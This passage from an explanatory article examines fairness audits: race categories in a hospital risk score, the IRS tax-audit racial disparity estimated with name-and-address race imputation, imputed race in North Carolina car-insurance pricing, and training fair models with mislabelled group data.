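A gap that comes only from the mix of patients can still do harm. The score misses 57% of the patients in group C who become critically ill, and the hospital may want better measurements that separate them from the rest.

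All these checks also assume that the recorded outcome, a doctor's decision to admit, is the right one to predict. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) uses records from the same Boston hospital and estimates that doctors admitted Asian patients at a risk of death of about 0.8%, compared with 0.3% for Black and white patients. If that is right, a model that predicts admissions perfectly will give an Asian patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient, and calibration can't reveal this.

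### How much detail to record

Analysts can merge detailed groups later but can't split a broad one, which is a good reason to record the detail even when some groups are too small to report. Movva and colleagues recommend that hospitals do this, but current research often lacks such detail. For example, *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) still reports Asian patients as one group. Offering detailed options only partly solves the problem, because 24% of the Asian adults in Au and colleagues' study didn't specify a group.

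More detailed race categories may also miss the groups on which a model does badly. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used an algorithm to search chest X-rays for groups of similar images with poor model performance. It found groups with under 60% accuracy, while most had around 90%. The low-accuracy groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, and comparisons using the recorded categories did not reveal them.

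### Official categories change

In 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget revised the US federal standard for measuring race for the first time since 1997 (OMB, 2024). The new standard adds a Middle Eastern or North African category and lists Hispanic or Latino alongside the races instead of in a separate question, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. The previous standard counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white, so an audit that follows the new one can report a different average for white patients, and a gap between groups that earlier audits didn't show, even if the software hasn't changed.

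Even a new category requires a decision about who belongs to it. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, gives 2024 estimates ranging from 3.1 to 5.2 million people, depending on how ancestry, race and other factors are counted.

The 2024 standard is still in effect, but the government may not keep it. In September 2025 OMB extended agencies' March 2029 compliance deadline by six months. That December an official said the government was reviewing the changes, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). OMB (2026) then postponed the deadline for agencies' action plans to March 2027. In September 2026 the administration proposed to stop asking about race in the census, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

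### Counting multiracial people

How an audit classifies people who belong to more than one category can also change its result. New York's hiring rules put them in a category of their own. Yan and colleagues put them in "other", together with Native American and Pacific Islander patients, so readers can learn little about any of that group's members from its result. The Boston records have a single field for race and ethnicity, so a patient listed as Hispanic doesn't also appear as Black or white.

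The choice matters most for small groups with many multiracial members. Suppose an employer selects 360 of 900 applicants who identify only as Native American (40%) and 360 of 600 who identify as both Native American and white (60%). If the highest group's selection rate is 60%, the impact ratio for applicants who identify only as Native American is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold. Counting everyone who identifies as Native American raises the selection rate to 48% (720 of 1,500) and the ratio to 0.8, which just meets the threshold.

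Counting people in every group they name includes them in the results for each one, but it makes the groups overlap. A standard test for the difference between two separate groups then doesn't work, because the same person may be in both. Methods that compare each group with the overall rate, such as Kearns and colleagues', can still be used.

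## US tax audits: measuring a racial gap when race was never recorded

Every fairness audit described so far had a record of race or sex for at least some people. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, doesn't ask for race on tax returns, so it has no record of it, and its audit selection software can't use it. Even so, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

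Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is largest for families with children. The IRS nearly always audits these claims by sending a letter that asks for documents. In about two thirds of cases it holds back the refund until the audit ends, and taxpayers who don't reply usually lose the credit.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

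A common way to fill in missing race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which turns a surname and a neighbourhood into a probability for each race. Elzayn and colleagues used a version called BIFSG that adds first names, which are better than surnames at identifying Black people. For a filer with first name F, surname S and neighbourhood G, let

L₁ = Pr(F | Black) · Pr(S | Black) · Pr(G | Black) · Pr(Black)

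and let L₀ be the same product for people who are not Black. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr(Black | F, S, G) = L₁ / (L₁ + L₀)

Suppose 12% of filers are Black. The odds that a random filer is Black are then 12/88, or 0.136. If a filer's first name is four times as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times and the neighbourhood twice, the odds rise to 0.136 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 3.27, which is a probability of 77%.

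Multiplying the three factors is correct only if first name, surname and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race:

Pr(F, S, G | race) = Pr(F | race) · Pr(S | race) · Pr(G | race)

Elzayn and colleagues think this is probably false. If the surname in the example adds no information once the first name is known, the odds should be only 0.136 × 4 × 2 = 1.09, which is a probability of 52%.

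The first-name data came from mortgage applications, the surname data from the 2010 census, and the neighbourhood data from a Census Bureau survey of areas with 600 to 3,000 people. All three were available for 73% of returns. For married couples filing jointly, the estimate covers only the first-named spouse. Hispanic and multiracial people count as not Black, so the results depend on a choice of categories like those in the previous section.

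The average estimated probability of being Black was 12.2%, the same as the Black share of the US population. To check individual probabilities, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, though somewhat low for people claiming the EITC.

### Why a cutoff misleads

In this invented example, the method gives 100 filers a probability of 0.8 of being Black and 900 filers a probability of 0.1. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The percentages are audit rates.

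| Probability of being Black | Black filers | Other filers | All filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2% of 80 | 1% of 20 | 1.8% of 100 |
| 0.1 | 1% of 90 | 0.5% of 810 | 0.55% of 900 |
| Everyone | 1.47% of 170 | 0.51% of 830 | 0.675% of 1,000 |

The true gap is 0.96 percentage points, but an analyst without race data sees only the first and last columns. The simplest approach is to label everyone with a probability above 0.5 as Black and everyone else as not Black. That gives a gap of 1.8 − 0.55 = 1.25 points, which is too large.

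Researchers had already noticed that imputed race tended to exaggerate gaps in lending. This mattered because the US consumer finance regulator had used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains the exaggeration with the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Each neighbourhood has 100 people. Group A makes up 70% of the rich one and group B makes up 70% of the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. A cutoff of 0.5 labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B. The measured gap is then 100 points instead of 40, because all the mislabelled members of B were approved and all the mislabelled members of A were refused.

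In another example, the lender approves members of B more often than their neighbours from A, but most members of B still live in the poor neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points in A's favour, and the cutoff gives an estimate of 46 points.

Chen and colleagues then tested cutoffs on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. They estimated race from location alone and found that cutoffs exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the error and left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%. The Black applicants who still had a label lived in heavily Black neighbourhoods, where lenders approved a smaller share of Black applicants than elsewhere.

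A low cutoff gave a smaller error because two opposite biases happened to offset each other, so it isn't a reliable fix. Fixed labels also cause problems in a regression, which the next section covers.

### Two estimates that don't need labels

Elzayn and colleagues kept the probabilities and used them in two ways. Let bᵢ be filer i's probability of being Black, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it didn't. The probabilistic estimator, which Chen and colleagues had proposed for lending, counts each person partly in both groups:

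Dₚ = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

In the example, there are on average 1.8 audits in the high-probability set and 4.95 in the low-probability set. The estimated audit rate is (0.8 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 4.95) / 170 = 1.14% for Black filers and (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 4.95) / 830 = 0.58% for others. The estimated gap is 0.56 percentage points.

This is too low because the formula splits the audits within each set in proportion to the probabilities. It assigns Black filers 80% of the audits in the high-probability set, although they received 89%, and 10% in the low-probability set, although they received 18%.

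The linear estimator is the slope from a regression of audits on probability:

Dₗ = Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²

where Ȳ and b̄ are averages. The slope predicts how much the audit rate would rise if the probability went from 0 to 1. With only two sets of people, it is (1.8 − 0.55) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.79 points.

This estimate is too high because it attributes the whole difference between the sets to race. Even among people of the same race, the audit rate is twice as high in the high-probability set, perhaps because people there are poorer.

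### When the true gap lies between them

Let D be the true gap, and let B be 1 for a Black filer and 0 for anyone else. Elzayn and colleagues prove that in a large sample

Dₚ = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

Dₗ = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the first line is positive if, among people with the same probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black filers more than others. The covariance in the second line is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher probability of being Black more. Both are positive in the example, so the first line gives 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56 points and the second gives 0.96 + 0.83 = 1.79 points.

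If the two covariances have the same sign, the true gap must lie between the two estimates. The linear estimate is the higher one if both covariances are positive and the lower one if both are negative. But if the signs differ, both estimates can be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the audit rates for Black and other filers in the example are swapped within each set. Black filers now have the lower audit rate overall, by 0.29 points. Yet their rate is still higher by 0.11 points in the probabilistic estimate and by 0.36 points in the linear estimate.

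So it is no reassurance that the two estimates agree about who faces more audits. They always do, because both divide the covariance between Y and b by a positive number, which is Var(B) for the probabilistic estimator and Var(b) for the linear one. It follows that

Dₚ / Dₗ = Var(b) / Var(B)

This ratio depends only on how well names and addresses predict race. It is 0.31 in the example and about 0.60 in the real tax data. If every probability were 0 or 1, the ratio would be 1 and the estimates would be equal.

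The argument therefore depends on the two signs, and Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both to be positive. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried parents may face more audits because of the rules on who can claim a child. Some research also finds that Black people with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and audits were more common in some lower income ranges.

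In the matched North Carolina data, which include self-reported race, both covariances were positive for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants. Voter records from six other states gave similar results. For people who didn't claim the credit, the sign of the second covariance was unclear, and their true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the linear estimate.

This evidence is good but indirect. Only 47% of the records had a unique match, and registered voters may differ from other taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the country, and the signs did not change, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics in the data.

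### Bounds without the North Carolina evidence

Economists call this partial identification. The data limit the answer to a range, and more data of the same kind wouldn't reduce it to a single number. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) calculate this range for an analyst who assumes nothing about the two covariances. The analyst has one dataset with decisions, names and addresses, and another with names, addresses and race, but can't link individuals between them. The range runs from the smallest to the largest gap consistent with both datasets.

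In the worked example, all 6.75 audits could have gone to Black filers, for a gap of 6.75 / 170 = 3.97 points, or all to other filers, for a gap of 0.81 points in the opposite direction. Elzayn and colleagues report that with the real tax data, too, these bounds couldn't show whether Black taxpayers faced more audits or fewer.

The bounds are wide partly because audits are rare. When the IRS audits about one return in 200, nearly any group of people with similar names and addresses includes enough Black filers, and enough others, that the people audited could all be Black or all be non-Black. In Chen and colleagues' example of the two neighbourhoods, by contrast, everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision, so the upper and lower bounds are both 40 points.

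Kallus and colleagues warn that any single estimate of a gap is spurious when the data are consistent with a range of values. An auditor who has no sample with recorded race is safer using their bounds, even if the bounds turn out too wide to answer the question. Elzayn and colleagues had such a sample and used it to learn the two signs, which narrowed the range enough to be useful.

### The gap in audit rates

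The main results cover about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The two middle columns show how much higher the audit rate was for Black taxpayers, in percentage points.

| | Probabilistic estimate | Linear estimate | Overall audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.53% |
| EITC claimants | 1.96 | 2.90 | 1.44% |
| Everyone else | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31% |

For all taxpayers, the probabilistic estimate corresponds to audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, which gives the ratio of 2.9. Because there are so many returns, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between these rates is narrow, at 0.81 to 0.82 percentage points. The remaining uncertainty comes from having to estimate race. The results were similar for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018, and when Elzayn and colleagues estimated race from location alone, which avoids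 the independence assumption.

About a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more than other people. In the main breakdown, 70% to 73% comes from different audit rates between Black and other claimants. This share is uncertain, since other reasonable breakdowns put it anywhere from 32% to 83%. Fortune (2024) reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of the audits of those claims.

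### How the purpose of an audit affects who gets one

These are comparisons of selection rates, so they don't show whether Black claimants had made more errors. The IRS usually learns of an error only by auditing the return, so Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014, for which the IRS had selected returns at random. They estimate that among claimants who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants at a higher rate.

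They then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants for audit, roughly the actual rate. Two simulations assume perfect knowledge of every return, and the other two use predictions from a machine-learning model with largely the same information as the IRS. The table shows the probabilistic estimates of the audit rates.

| Returns selected | Black claimants | Other claimants |
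|---|---|---|
| By the IRS, for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underreported tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest credit overclaims, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

In a simulation, auditing the people with the most underreported tax from any source would reverse the racial gap in audits, while looking only for people who claim too much in credits nearly reproduces it. The IRS keeps its selection method secret, so the simulation uses a substitute, but public documents describe the main program for EITC audits as a search for people who don't qualify for credits.

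The two goals direct audits toward different kinds of taxpayer error. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits usually involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others made this error. They think the rules are probably part of the reason, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner often can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child.

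The simulations also suggest that the goal of finding overclaimed credits explains only part of the gap. With perfect knowledge, such a search would produce a gap of about 1.1 percentage points among claimants, compared with an actual gap of about 2. Some of the remaining gap may come from data that predict errors less well for Black taxpayers.

The IRS told its inspector general that it aims to select people for audit solely on their risk of noncompliance. Both goals fit that aim, but they produce racial gaps in opposite directions, so the agency has to choose between them even if its software leaves out race.

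Cost is a practical argument for the credit-focused search. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that switching the search to total underreporting would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. In the simulations based on predictions, the average error found per audit would rise by only about 70%, from $5,952 to $10,164. An agency with a fixed budget would therefore have to audit far fewer claimants and might find less unpaid tax in total.

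### What the IRS changed

The study first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. That May, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate that the agency did not and would not consider race in choosing returns to audit. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said its own research had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits, and said it had changed how its risk score used information about where children live. It also announced two trials of new selection methods and promised to publish the results.

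The agency had found one likely cause in its own data. It checks claims against Social Security records of children's parents, which were more often incomplete for Black and Hispanic fathers. The IRS has since filled in the missing information for many mothers but far fewer fathers, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report from the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA).

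IRS staff also blamed dishonest tax preparers. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says the subcommittee couldn't verify this. By the IRS's estimates, Black people made up 26% of the claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of all claimants. That difference is too small to explain much of why Black people were audited at about three times the rate of others.

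*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, found a problem with how the IRS judged its audits. The IRS mainly measured success by how few audits ended with no change to the tax bill. But when people didn't answer its letter, the IRS disallowed their claim and counted the audit as a success. IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to answer. Because the IRS used past results to plan new audits, it could keep selecting the kinds of people who don't reply instead of those who owe more tax. GAO also found risk scores that varied by sex and had not changed since 2001.

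The largest change was that the number of audits fell. TIGTA reports that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a 53% drop. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024.

Fewer audits reduce the gap in percentage points even if the selection method stays the same. If every claimant's chance of an audit had fallen by 53%, the estimated audit rate would have dropped from 3.00% to 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.49% for others. The gap would have shrunk from 1.96 points to 0.92, but Black claimants would still have faced audits at 2.9 times the rate of others. An evaluation of the new scoring model therefore needs to report the ratio as well as the difference.

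The IRS planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers with BIFSG once most of the audits had closed. However, TIGTA found that the agency had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity and hadn't decided how it would use the results. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

### Where the work stands in 2026

The change of administration in January 2025 disrupted this work. Within days of the inauguration, the Treasury's Equity Hub, which studied whether the department's programs served all groups, was told that its staff were going on leave, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025). The IRS research unit that estimates taxpayers' race also shrank, losing 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

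Enforcement as a whole has shrunk too. The number of IRS staff in examination and collection fell from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, and new audits of individual returns fell by 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to CFO Brew. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 to 58,000 in 2024, but Taxgirl (2026) reports that they fell in 2025, as did audits of people with lower incomes.

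One of the two trials uses machine learning to find false business expenses on returns that claim credits, which follows the study's suggestion to look beyond the credits themselves. TIGTA had expected preliminary results from this trial in June 2025. Apparently no one has published an estimate of whether the racial gap has changed since the reforms. In July 2026, GAO still listed all six of its 2024 recommendations as open, with no updates since January 2025.

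The agency has somewhat tightened its rules on AI. Its updated policy classifies any AI that influences whether someone is audited as "high-impact" and requires the agency to track it, according to Money (2026).

There is new pressure to audit people who claim credits. The share of refundable credit payments that the IRS classes as improper rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion (Cohn 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The Treasury's advisory committee said in 2024 that earlier reports of improper payments had led Congress and government watchdogs to push for more EITC audits.

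## Car insurance prices in North Carolina: when race is recorded wrongly

Unlike the tax researchers, many auditors assign each person a single race, usually the most probable one, and so put some people in the wrong group. Self-reported records also contain errors, because some people hide their race or sex for fear of discrimination. The number of errors and whom they affect determine how much the errors distort a fairness comparison.

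### Random errors hide part of a gap

In the simplest case, the errors have nothing to do with the outcome, so the people wrongly labelled as group 1 are typical members of group 0, and vice versa. Let r₁ and r₀ be the true rates in the two groups. Let q₁ be the share of people labelled group 1 who really belong to it, and q₀ the share of people labelled group 0 who really belong to that. The measured rates are then

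labelled group 1: q₁r₁ + (1 − q₁)r₀

labelled group 0: q₀r₀ + (1 − q₀)r₁

and subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true gap

Suppose a lender refuses 30% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and 74% of the group 1 labels and 80% of the group 0 labels are right. The measured refusal rates are then 27.4% and 22%, so the 10-point gap appears to be 5.4 points, or 0.54 times its true size. This factor is between 0 and 1 as long as the labels are better than chance, so errors of this kind can hide a gap but can't exaggerate it.

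Random labelling errors shrink the measured gap most when one group is small. Suppose group 1 is 5% of the population and clerks give a random 10% of everybody the wrong label. Nine in ten members of group 1 have the right label, but mislabelled members of group 0 outnumber them, so only 32.1% of the people labelled group 1 belong there. Of the people labelled group 0, 99.4% belong there. The factor is 0.321 + 0.994 − 1, or about 0.32, so a 10-point gap looks like one of 3.2 points.

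### Labels for 1.85 million voters

Real errors are rarely this random. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested imputed race labels on 1,851,858 registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. They estimated each voter's race with BIFSG, the name-and-address method from the tax study, and used the most probable race as the label.

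| Reported race | Labelled Black | Labelled white | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 280,480 | 140,072 | 13,273 | 433,825 |
| White | 82,036 | 1,126,267 | 29,865 | 1,238,168 |
| Any other | 17,165 | 41,613 | 121,087 | 179,865 |
| Total | 379,681 | 1,307,952 | 164,225 | 1,851,858 |

Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% had reported being Black. But only 64.7% of Black voters were labelled Black, and 32% were labelled white.

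The researchers then gave every voter a car insurance premium from a price comparison website. Each premium is the average monthly price, from up to six insurers, for a driver of the voter's age group and sex in the voter's ZIP code (postal area). The imaginary driver has a clean record, good credit, minimum cover and a 2017 Honda Accord. Regressing these premiums on race labels, with no other variables, gives the difference between each group's average premium and the white average, in dollars a month:

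| | Reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Imputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The middle column shows what random errors would have done. To calculate it, Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average premium for their reported race and then compared the voters by label. The result for any label is a weighted average:

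average for label j = Σₖ (people of race k with label j × average for race k) / (all people with label j)

The people labelled Black include 82,036 white voters, so their average price is only $2.08 above the true white average. The people labelled white include 140,072 Black voters, so their average price is $0.37 above the true white average. The gap between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71. Mixing groups can never widen the largest gap between them, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it.

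But with the imputed labels, the Black–white gap was $3.42, twice the gap from mixing alone and 29% larger than the gap with reported race.

### Errors that follow the map

The labels exaggerate the gap because an address affects both the premium and the label. A Black voter in a mostly white area is more likely to be labeled white, and a white voter in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labeled Black. In these data, mostly Black areas tend to have higher premiums. The errors therefore move Black people with low premiums out of the Black group and white people with high premiums into it.

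In an invented example, insurance costs $40 a month in the east of a town, where 80 Black and 20 white people live, and $30 in the west, where 20 Black and 80 white people live. Black residents pay $38 on average and white residents pay $32, a gap of $6. If an auditor mislabels a random 20 people of each race, the formula gives a measured gap of 0.6 × $6 = $3.60. If the auditor instead labels everyone in the east Black and everyone in the west white, 20 people of each race are still mislabeled, but the measured gap is $10. Both sets of labels are 80% accurate, so an accuracy figure can't show whether a measured gap is too small or too large.

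Xin and colleagues checked for this pattern in the 100 ZIP codes in their data. In a ZIP code with an average share of Black voters, the labels undercounted them by about 540. This undercount shrank by about 22 for every 100 Black voters above the number that an average share would give. The paper defines the error with the opposite sign, but only this reading matches its totals. The trend implies that, in a ZIP code of average size, the labels undercount Black voters when their true share is below about 36% and overcount them when it is above.

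Some of the errors were still correlated with premiums after the researchers controlled for each area's racial makeup, income, poverty and unemployment. The evidence for this is weaker, especially for Black voters, because there are only 100 ZIP codes.

Control variables made the Black–white gap smaller, but imputed labels still exaggerated it by about the same proportion. With controls for age and sex, the gap was $2.55 with reported race and $3.26 with imputed labels. Adding the area's income, poverty and unemployment reduced these figures to $1.74 and $2.27. In both cases the imputed figure is about 30% too high. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the reported and imputed figures were nearly the same once the controls were added.

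The premiums in these data are area averages, identical for people of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code, so the study cannot show whether insurers treat neighbours differently. Actual premiums also depend on factors such as driving records and credit, which are less closely tied to location, so the labels would probably exaggerate a gap in actual premiums less than a gap in these averages. The study does clearly show that labels can err in either direction, as did earlier lending studies that Xin and colleagues cite.

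### Where regulators use imputed race

American lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, except on mortgage applications. Regulators who suspect discrimination in car loans therefore have to estimate borrowers' race. In the 2013 case against Ally Bank, $80 million of the settlement was for borrowers whom the regulators believed Ally had overcharged. By 2016, regulators had brought similar cases against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies and Fifth Third Bank. In a 2015 report, Republican staff of a House committee called the method of estimating race "junk science".

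Insurance regulators have since taken an interest. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. As Xin and colleagues describe it, the state's 2023 draft rule for life insurance would require a test every year:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race with BIFSG.
2. It regresses approvals and premiums on the estimated race, with controls for policy type, amount insured, age, sex and tobacco use.
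3. If a gap is statistically significant and larger than a set threshold, the insurer must find out which of its data sources contribute to it.

This type of regression overestimated the Black–white price gap in North Carolina. With a threshold of $3 a month, the test would have flagged the gap, although the true gap was only $2.66. If the errors in recorded race had been random and the threshold $2, the test would have missed the gap. In 2024, an industry group proposed a more flexible version of the test that would allow other ways to estimate race and more freedom in choosing controls.

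New York's approach is looser. In a July 2024 letter, its financial regulator encourages insurers to check whether their prices or decisions disproportionately harm a protected group. The regulator doesn't expect insurers to collect data on race for this purpose and lets them infer it with "accepted statistical methodologies".

The 2026 proposal to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule moved federal policy away from comparisons of this kind, at least in employment. But states are the main insurance regulators in the US, so rescinding hiring guidelines wouldn't by itself stop Colorado or New York from requiring tests.

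Xin and colleagues recommend treating a gap measured with imputed race as a reason to investigate, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. They also point to a British government proposal for trusted third parties that would hold people's demographic data and run the comparison without showing the insurer anyone's race.

### Why a fair model can be unfair to the true groups

Developers also use group labels to train models, usually by requiring that the gap between groups stay below some limit. If the labels are wrong, the gap can be below the limit for the recorded groups but above it for the true groups.

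When there are two groups and the errors are random, a developer can correct for the errors by tightening the limit on the recorded gap. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove that the true gap is within a limit τ exactly when the recorded gap is within (q₁ + q₀ − 1)τ. With the first example's shares of 74% and 80%, a developer who wants a true gap of at most 5 points must keep the recorded gap to at most 2.7 points. If the recorded gap is exactly zero, no adjustment is needed, because the true gap is also zero.

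They tested this method on the COMPAS reoffending data after flipping 15% of the race labels at random. Ordinary training broke the limit by a wide margin, while training with the tighter limit roughly met the original limit and made only slightly more errors. The method requires an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. In a test on bar exam results, a moderately inaccurate estimate did little harm.

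This simple rule can fail if the errors are related to the model's decisions. Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and its records put 200 people from each group in the other one. Its software selects 500 of the 1,000 people recorded as A and 500 of the 1,000 recorded as B, which looks perfectly equal. But the selections could break down like this:

| | Recorded as A | Recorded as B | Selected overall |
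|---|---|---|---|
| Truly A | 300 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 30% |
| Truly B | 200 of 200 | 500 of 800 | 70% |

The recorded gap is zero, but the true gap is 40 points. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves that the error can't be larger than this at the same rate of misrecording. If the records have the right number of people in each group but misplace a share γ of a group's members, that group's true rate can differ from its recorded rate by at most γ. Here γ is 20%, and group A's true rate is 20 points lower than its recorded rate.

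### Training for the worst case

Wang and colleagues propose two ways to guarantee fairness for the true groups. The first, distributionally robust optimization, uses only an upper limit on the share of each group that the records misplace. The model must satisfy the fairness constraint for every possible group that differs from the recorded one by no more than that limit. This is safe but demanding, because most of those possible groups are very different from the true one.

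The other method, soft group assignment, requires a small sample in which both the recorded and the true group are known. The sample might show that 80% of people recorded as A truly belong to A. The model must then be fair under every way of distributing true membership that is consistent with those shares. Kallus and colleagues developed bounds of this kind for audits, and soft group assignment applies them in training. Because the sample rules out many of the possibilities that the first method must allow for, soft group assignment usually reduces accuracy less.

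The researchers tested both methods on American incomes, with three racial groups, and on Taiwanese credit card defaults, with three levels of education. They gave between 10% and 50% of people a wrong group at random. As the share of wrong labels grew, ordinary constrained training increasingly violated the constraints for the true groups. Both robust methods satisfied the constraints on average at every error rate tested, but their predictions became less accurate. With correct labels, the constraint had almost no effect on accuracy, raising the error rate on incomes from 14.5% to 14.6%. The lost accuracy therefore came mostly from not knowing who belonged to which group. Developers have to watch accuracy as well as fairness, because a model that refuses everybody also satisfies these constraints.

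*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) uses a less pessimistic method. It rewrites the constraint using the estimated error rates, so that a model that meets the new version for the recorded groups should meet the original for the true ones. The method extends Lamy and colleagues' idea to more than two groups and to measures such as precision.

### How much error is too much

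A recent experiment shows how quickly wrong labels can cancel the benefit of fair training when nobody corrects for them. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether people would call the person in a photograph attractive. Their method splits the features the model extracts from a photograph into two sets and makes the prediction without the set that contains the most information about the person's sex. It needs sex labels for the training photographs to learn which features those are. They made some of these labels wrong or removed them, without changing any settings. The table shows the gap in selection rates between men and women and how much of the original improvement remained.

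| Sex labels | Gap in points | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no labels used | 52.8 | |
| All correct | 18.3 | 100% |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 | 71% |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 | None |
| 10% missing | 21.8 | 90% |
| 30% missing | 28.0 | 72% |
| 50% missing | 36.7 | 47% |
| 70% missing | 46.5 | 18% |

Getting 10% of the labels wrong did as much damage as losing 30% of them. A likely reason is that the method penalizes a measure of dependence, and wrong labels shrink that measure by the square of q₁ + q₀ − 1. Missing labels don't shrink it in this way. For two groups of about equal size, q₁ + q₀ − 1 is 0.8 when 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.4 when 30% are, so the penalty falls to about 64% and 16% of its full strength. If this explanation is right, a developer who knew the error rate could recover some of the benefit by giving the penalty more weight.

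The result suggests leaving a doubtful label blank instead of guessing. But the blanks in this experiment were random. A developer who keeps only the labels that can be inferred with near certainty from names and addresses will keep an unrepresentative set of people, as Chen and colleagues found when they raised the cutoff for assigning a race to mortgage applicants.

Other methods may be less sensitive to wrong labels. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) presents a way to compress a large training set into a few artificial examples without adding bias. Its results worsened gradually as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 50%, but they generally remained fairer than those of ordinary compression. In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), however, a new, more elaborate method was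 only as fair as an older one, within the margin of error, when 20% of the sex labels in income data were wrong.

All of these experiments used random errors, so they can't show how well the methods would work with errors like those in North Carolina. Wang and colleagues' guarantees cover such errors in principle, if the limit or the sample is accurate.

### Correcting with self-reported race

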